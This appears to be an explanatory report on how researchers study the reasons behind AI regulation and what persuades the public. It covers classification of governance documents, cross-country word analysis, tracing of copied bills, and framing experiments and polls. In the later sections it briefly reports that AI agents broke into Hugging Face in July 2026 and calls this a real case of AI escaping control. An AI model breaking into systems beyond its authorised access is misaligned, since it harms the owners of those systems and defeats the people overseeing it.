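| Risk | Nearest rationale | Documents that mention it | Documents with clear measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals that conflict with human goals | Alignment | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Loss of privacy | Rights | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | Rights | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | National security | 112 (16%) | 48 |
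| People lose agency and autonomy | Control by people | 64 (9%) | 16 |
| Power becomes concentrated | Control by the public | 21 (3%) | 1 |

These figures are a better guide to how often each concern appears than the 91-policy study. Alignment was a minor theme in federal documents up to January 2026, and concentration of power was even rarer. But a document can mention a risk without giving it as a reason for a restriction. Failed bills also count the same as laws in force, and the count ends before the calls to slow down AI in the summer and autumn of 2026.

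The figures depend on how accurately the language model classifies the documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a trial that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, which is a useful pilot but a very small test for 24 risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, the project that produced the classifications, says a systematic validation is still under way. The initiative's *Risk Subdomain* also reports that its models tend to mark a risk as covered when the document does not really cover it, so the true number of documents on alignment may be lower than 38.

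Models can also misapply a category. On its *AI Governance Map* page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative set aside its result for "governance failure" because the model had not interpreted the term accurately enough. Hung and colleagues describe a rule that counts a document only if it explains how governance might fail, and the model still found this risk in 267 of the 684 documents. People would need to check those documents by hand to tell whether the rule solved the problem.

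### The same words in Washington and Beijing

Computers can also show how different governments use the same word. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, China and the EU published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases through each text and recorded which terms appeared together. They then ranked the neighbours of "safety" by a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

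NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p* is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair of terms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 windows contain "safety" and 50 contain "health". If the two words were unrelated, about five windows would contain both, and the pair would score 0. If all 50 windows with "health" also contained "safety", the pair would score ln(10) / −ln(0.05), or about 0.77. A pair scores 1 if the two words only appear together.

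| | Closest neighbours of "safety" | How Guo and Zhang interpret this |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | AI is a system that engineers should make dependable |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | AI is infrastructure that the state must keep in order |
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | AI is a product that must pass certification |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the governments use the same terms but regulate different things. This would help to explain why agreement on wording has so far led to little else. For example, when Trump and Xi both endorse human control of AI, American officials might picture an engineer who can switch a system off, while Chinese officials might picture the state supervising what AI publishes.

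The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, especially for the United States. As the window moves through a text, a word that occurs once falls inside 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, so each of the two leading American results seems to rest on a single mention, perhaps in the same sentence. "Stability" appears in 135 windows in the Chinese texts, or about nine mentions, which is better but still few.

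Language also explains some of the contrast. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese texts would appear to merge the two ideas whatever the government intended. The types of text differ too, since the EU's include a detailed product law and China's include a broad diplomatic initiative. A product law would probably mention health and certification in any country.

Guo and Zhang's most far-reaching claim is that technical adjustments cannot reconcile the three systems. But governments can reach some agreements without a common idea of safety. The United States and China, for example, only have to agree on what to report through their incident channel.

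### Tracing copied sentences

Computers can measure copied language more easily than meaning. In a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Pham and colleagues searched their 1,804 bills for language from three model bills, which are templates for legislators to adapt. The model bills came from the software company Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC).

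The computer compared sentences of at least ten words by counting the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten sentences from the template had a match of 80% or more.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the total, closely followed one of the three templates. Legislators also borrow from one another and from templates the researchers did not test, so copying may still be common. The method also works well on a single bill. It showed that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which the ACLU supports, follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits the part on data security. An interviewer could ask the sponsors why they left it out.

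This study has a better outside check than the others. In 2024, journalists at The Record found Workday's language in six state bills. Pham and colleagues found most of the same bills, plus one in Oklahoma that the journalists had not listed, but missed a Connecticut bill because it fell below their threshold. Agreement between two separate investigations is good evidence that the method works, though a strict threshold can miss a real case.

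Two sentences can match almost perfectly and still differ in meaning. Adding "not" to "A developer may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk" reverses its meaning but leaves the two versions more than 90% alike. Researchers can also use copied language to trace where a sentence came from, but not to learn why a legislator chose it. A senator might use the Lawyers' Committee's text because she shares its concern for civil rights, or because she needs to draft a bill quickly.

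### What a sound study needs

The most important check is a sample that people have coded by hand. Two people should code the same documents without seeing the computer's answers, and the researchers should report how much the two agree beyond chance. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the computer has made a mistake or the category is unclear.

The sample has to be large enough to include rare reasons. If 6% of documents mention alignment, a random sample of six has about a 70% chance of including none of them. A better test would have readers check the 38 documents that Claude linked to alignment and a sample of the other 646. Suppose they agree with 30 of the 38 and find two that Claude missed in a sample of 100, which would suggest about 13 missed documents in all. Claude would have been right about 79% of the documents it picked (30 of 38), but would have found only about 70% of those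 that discuss alignment (30 of 43). The second figure would be very uncertain with only two misses in the sample, so readers would need to check several hundred documents.

Researchers should also score unrelated texts, such as a law on fishing licences, to see what a meaningless score looks like. They should then vary their method one choice at a time. If a bill's label changes from rights to national security when they average its passages or use a different language model, the label reflects the method more than the bill.

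A study of rationales also has to code reasons, not just topics. For every restriction, the coder should record the stated harm, who or what causes it, and whether the passage restricts, promotes or exempts the activity. A language model can do the first pass if it has to quote the sentence behind each answer. A person can then check each quotation in seconds, and would see, for example, that the AI Act's passage on national security is an exemption.

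## Surveys that test which reasons persuade the public

Researchers can identify the reasons a law gives by coding its text, but they have to survey the public to learn whether those reasons persuade anyone. The most reliable method is a framing experiment, in which researchers describe the same policy to everyone, vary only the reason given for it, and randomly assign who reads which version.

### How a framing experiment works

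Suppose 2,000 people say whether they support a pause in training the most capable AI models. A computer picks half of them at random to read that the pause would keep AI under human control. The other half read that it would stop terrorists from using AI. In the first group 60% support the pause, and in the second 54%. Because chance formed the groups, they should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so only the wording or luck can explain the gap. The margin of error for the gap is

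1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The gap is six points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. A third group that reads no reason at all gives a baseline. If 60% of that group also support the pause, the argument about control added nothing and the one about terrorism put people off.

An ordinary poll asks everyone several questions. If 60% support a pause and 54% support export controls, the difference may come from the policies rather than the reasons for them. Earlier questions can also influence later answers.

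Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans that framed AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. The positive framing made people more optimistic about those effects and lowered their support for regulating AI.

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters from 10–11 June 2026. The institute campaigns for caution, and when it announced an earlier poll in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, it said voters "want lawmakers to act". In the June survey, it asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a temporary ban on anyone building more powerful systems until research had proved them safe.

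| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was standards. The same people answered all three questions, so at least 42% of them chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. For these voters, the ban was a way to avoid having no rules. Similarly, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with safety rules instead of one without.

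The institute also compares eight "framings" of federal oversight. Support was lowest, at 59%, for government tests focused on national security risks. But the eight questions describe different policies, and several of the more popular ones also mention security, so this result does not show that national security is a weak reason. For example, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests, and its supporters' argument included stopping "adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology". In a separate question, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage ahead of developers' freedom to innovate.

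The survey appears to be an ordinary poll, although the institute writes in its notes on method that it used "split-sample experiments", in which different people see different wordings. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives a smaller number of respondents wherever only some people answered a question, and it gives no smaller number for any of the eight. The institute's detailed tables (AI Policy Institute, 2026) show that all 1,007 people answered each of the three choices above. If voters saw the questions in the published order, they had read about cyberattacks and bioweapons several times before they chose between standards and no regulation.

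Voters agreed most strongly with three statements about control. In the first two, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show they can control it. These figures probably overstate firm support, because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, and neither statement mentioned a drawback or an objection. The third statement, which 84% accepted, said both that losing control is a serious risk and that Congress should address it, so respondents could not agree with only one of those claims.

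### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners also want to know which reasons would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling.

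A simple score for such a test is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

If people saw a message 100 times and picked it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times, it would score 0.25. The jobs theme had the highest average score, followed by children, and extinction had the lowest. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to the national security rationale, did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

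The method forces people to choose, and it measures how far apart the messages are as well as their order. But the scores only compare the messages with one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. The test had no control group that read no message, so it cannot show whether extinction messages made people more or less willing to act. It also relied on people's own judgement of what would move them. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried about jobs but rarely saw the issue as political, because they felt retraining was their own responsibility.

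Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and hope that anger about present harms will lead to rules that also prevent catastrophes. A scandal about chatbots and children might lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also apply to more dangerous models. They concede that it might lead only to parental controls. Companion chatbots also need little computing power, so voters who want to protect children from them have little reason to support a limit on training compute, the main restriction in MIRI's draft treaty.

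### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics, such as the journalist Kayser-Bril, think talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about extinction, five about present harms, five about benefits, or none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

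On a scale from 1 to 5, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people continued to rate as more likely than catastrophe.

One result in the second study pointed the other way, with people who read about extinction rating the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and largest study found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. After a correction for this, the drop narrowly failed the test.

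The experiments are good evidence that a single exposure to alarming news does not make people forget about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. They provide no evidence about officials, whose committees have limited time for hearings and can't take up two issues at once as easily as a voter can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and to regulators' attention.

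### Safety or staying ahead of China

Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its AI lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the company's February poll, more voters expected AI to make people's lives worse than better. In March 2025, most voters had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Many people therefore want both safety and a lead over China, but choose safety when asked to rank the two.

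Other pollsters have posed similar choices, including Gallup (2025), Fox News (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025), Rutgers University (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Poll | Cautious option | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
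| Balara | A careful approach | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% |

Respondents preferred the cautious option on every question, by margins of 34 to 77 points. The margin was smallest where that option was called "strict" and the alternative promised innovation. None of the questions quantified the downsides of caution. "More slowly" could mean a month's delay or ten years without a cure, and "falling behind China" could mean lost sales or a lost war. GovAI (2019), a research group that studies AI governance, had already concluded that anyone who warns Americans about an arms race with China needs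 to explain the policy trade-offs.

Voters are less united about working with other countries. A May 2026 Fox News poll found that six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. Independents were evenly divided. Any treaty would have to overcome that division, however popular AI safety is.

### Worry, support and priority

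By autumn 2026, some polls suggested that most Americans wanted a ban, while others suggested that they did not. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Mousicos' *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Yet when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. People who prefer a slowdown may still support a ban if a poll doesn't offer a slowdown as an option.

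Other apparent contradictions arise because polls measure different things. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 voters that ended in early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, ranked other issues higher.

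| What the question measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Worry that AI could threaten human survival | 73% (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| Belief that AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% (Jain) |
| Support for safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| AI as one of the voter's top two issues | 6% (Jain) |

These answers are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% does not think it likely but has good reason to worry, and may support safety standards because they seem to impose little burden. She may still base her vote on food prices. Legislators pay most attention to the last figure, which helps explain why a policy with 86% support can fail to become law.

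The public's fears also do not match any one rationale. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. The phrase does not specify which humans. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in Labow's poll 39% thought neither party could handle AI well. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people would most trust independent experts to regulate AI.

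### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

The institute's survey, the message test and the headline experiments all came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Three questions allow a rough comparison of opinion before and after the break-in. The earlier figures include one from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and one from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which reported Quinnipiac's previous poll.

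| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63%, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 64%, September 2026 (Labow) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55%, March 2026 (Bloomberg Government) | 53%, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) |
| The government should regulate AI more | 60%, December 2025 (Navigator Research) | 66%, October 2026 (Navigator Research) |

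The general mood hardly moved. The first comparison is loose because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The second is more reliable because it uses the same pollster. Demand for regulation rose, but much else happened over those ten months, including the release of more capable models and an election campaign. The general mood may have settled earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and August 2023, and has stayed within two points of 52% since.

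Broad findings from before July, such as the preference for rules over no rules, therefore probably still hold. The ranking of messages is less certain. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction messages fail partly because nobody has experienced anything like an AI escaping control, but since July there has been a real case. In July and August the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then the Hugging Face break-in, and finally future catastrophes.

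Focus groups are too small to settle which reasons persuade the public, and Engagious did not assign messages at random. A better test would show several thousand people the same proposal and the same cost, and randomly assign each person one reason or none. Researchers would then ask separately whether people were worried, whether they supported the proposal and whether they would sign a petition on the next page, and count how many signed.
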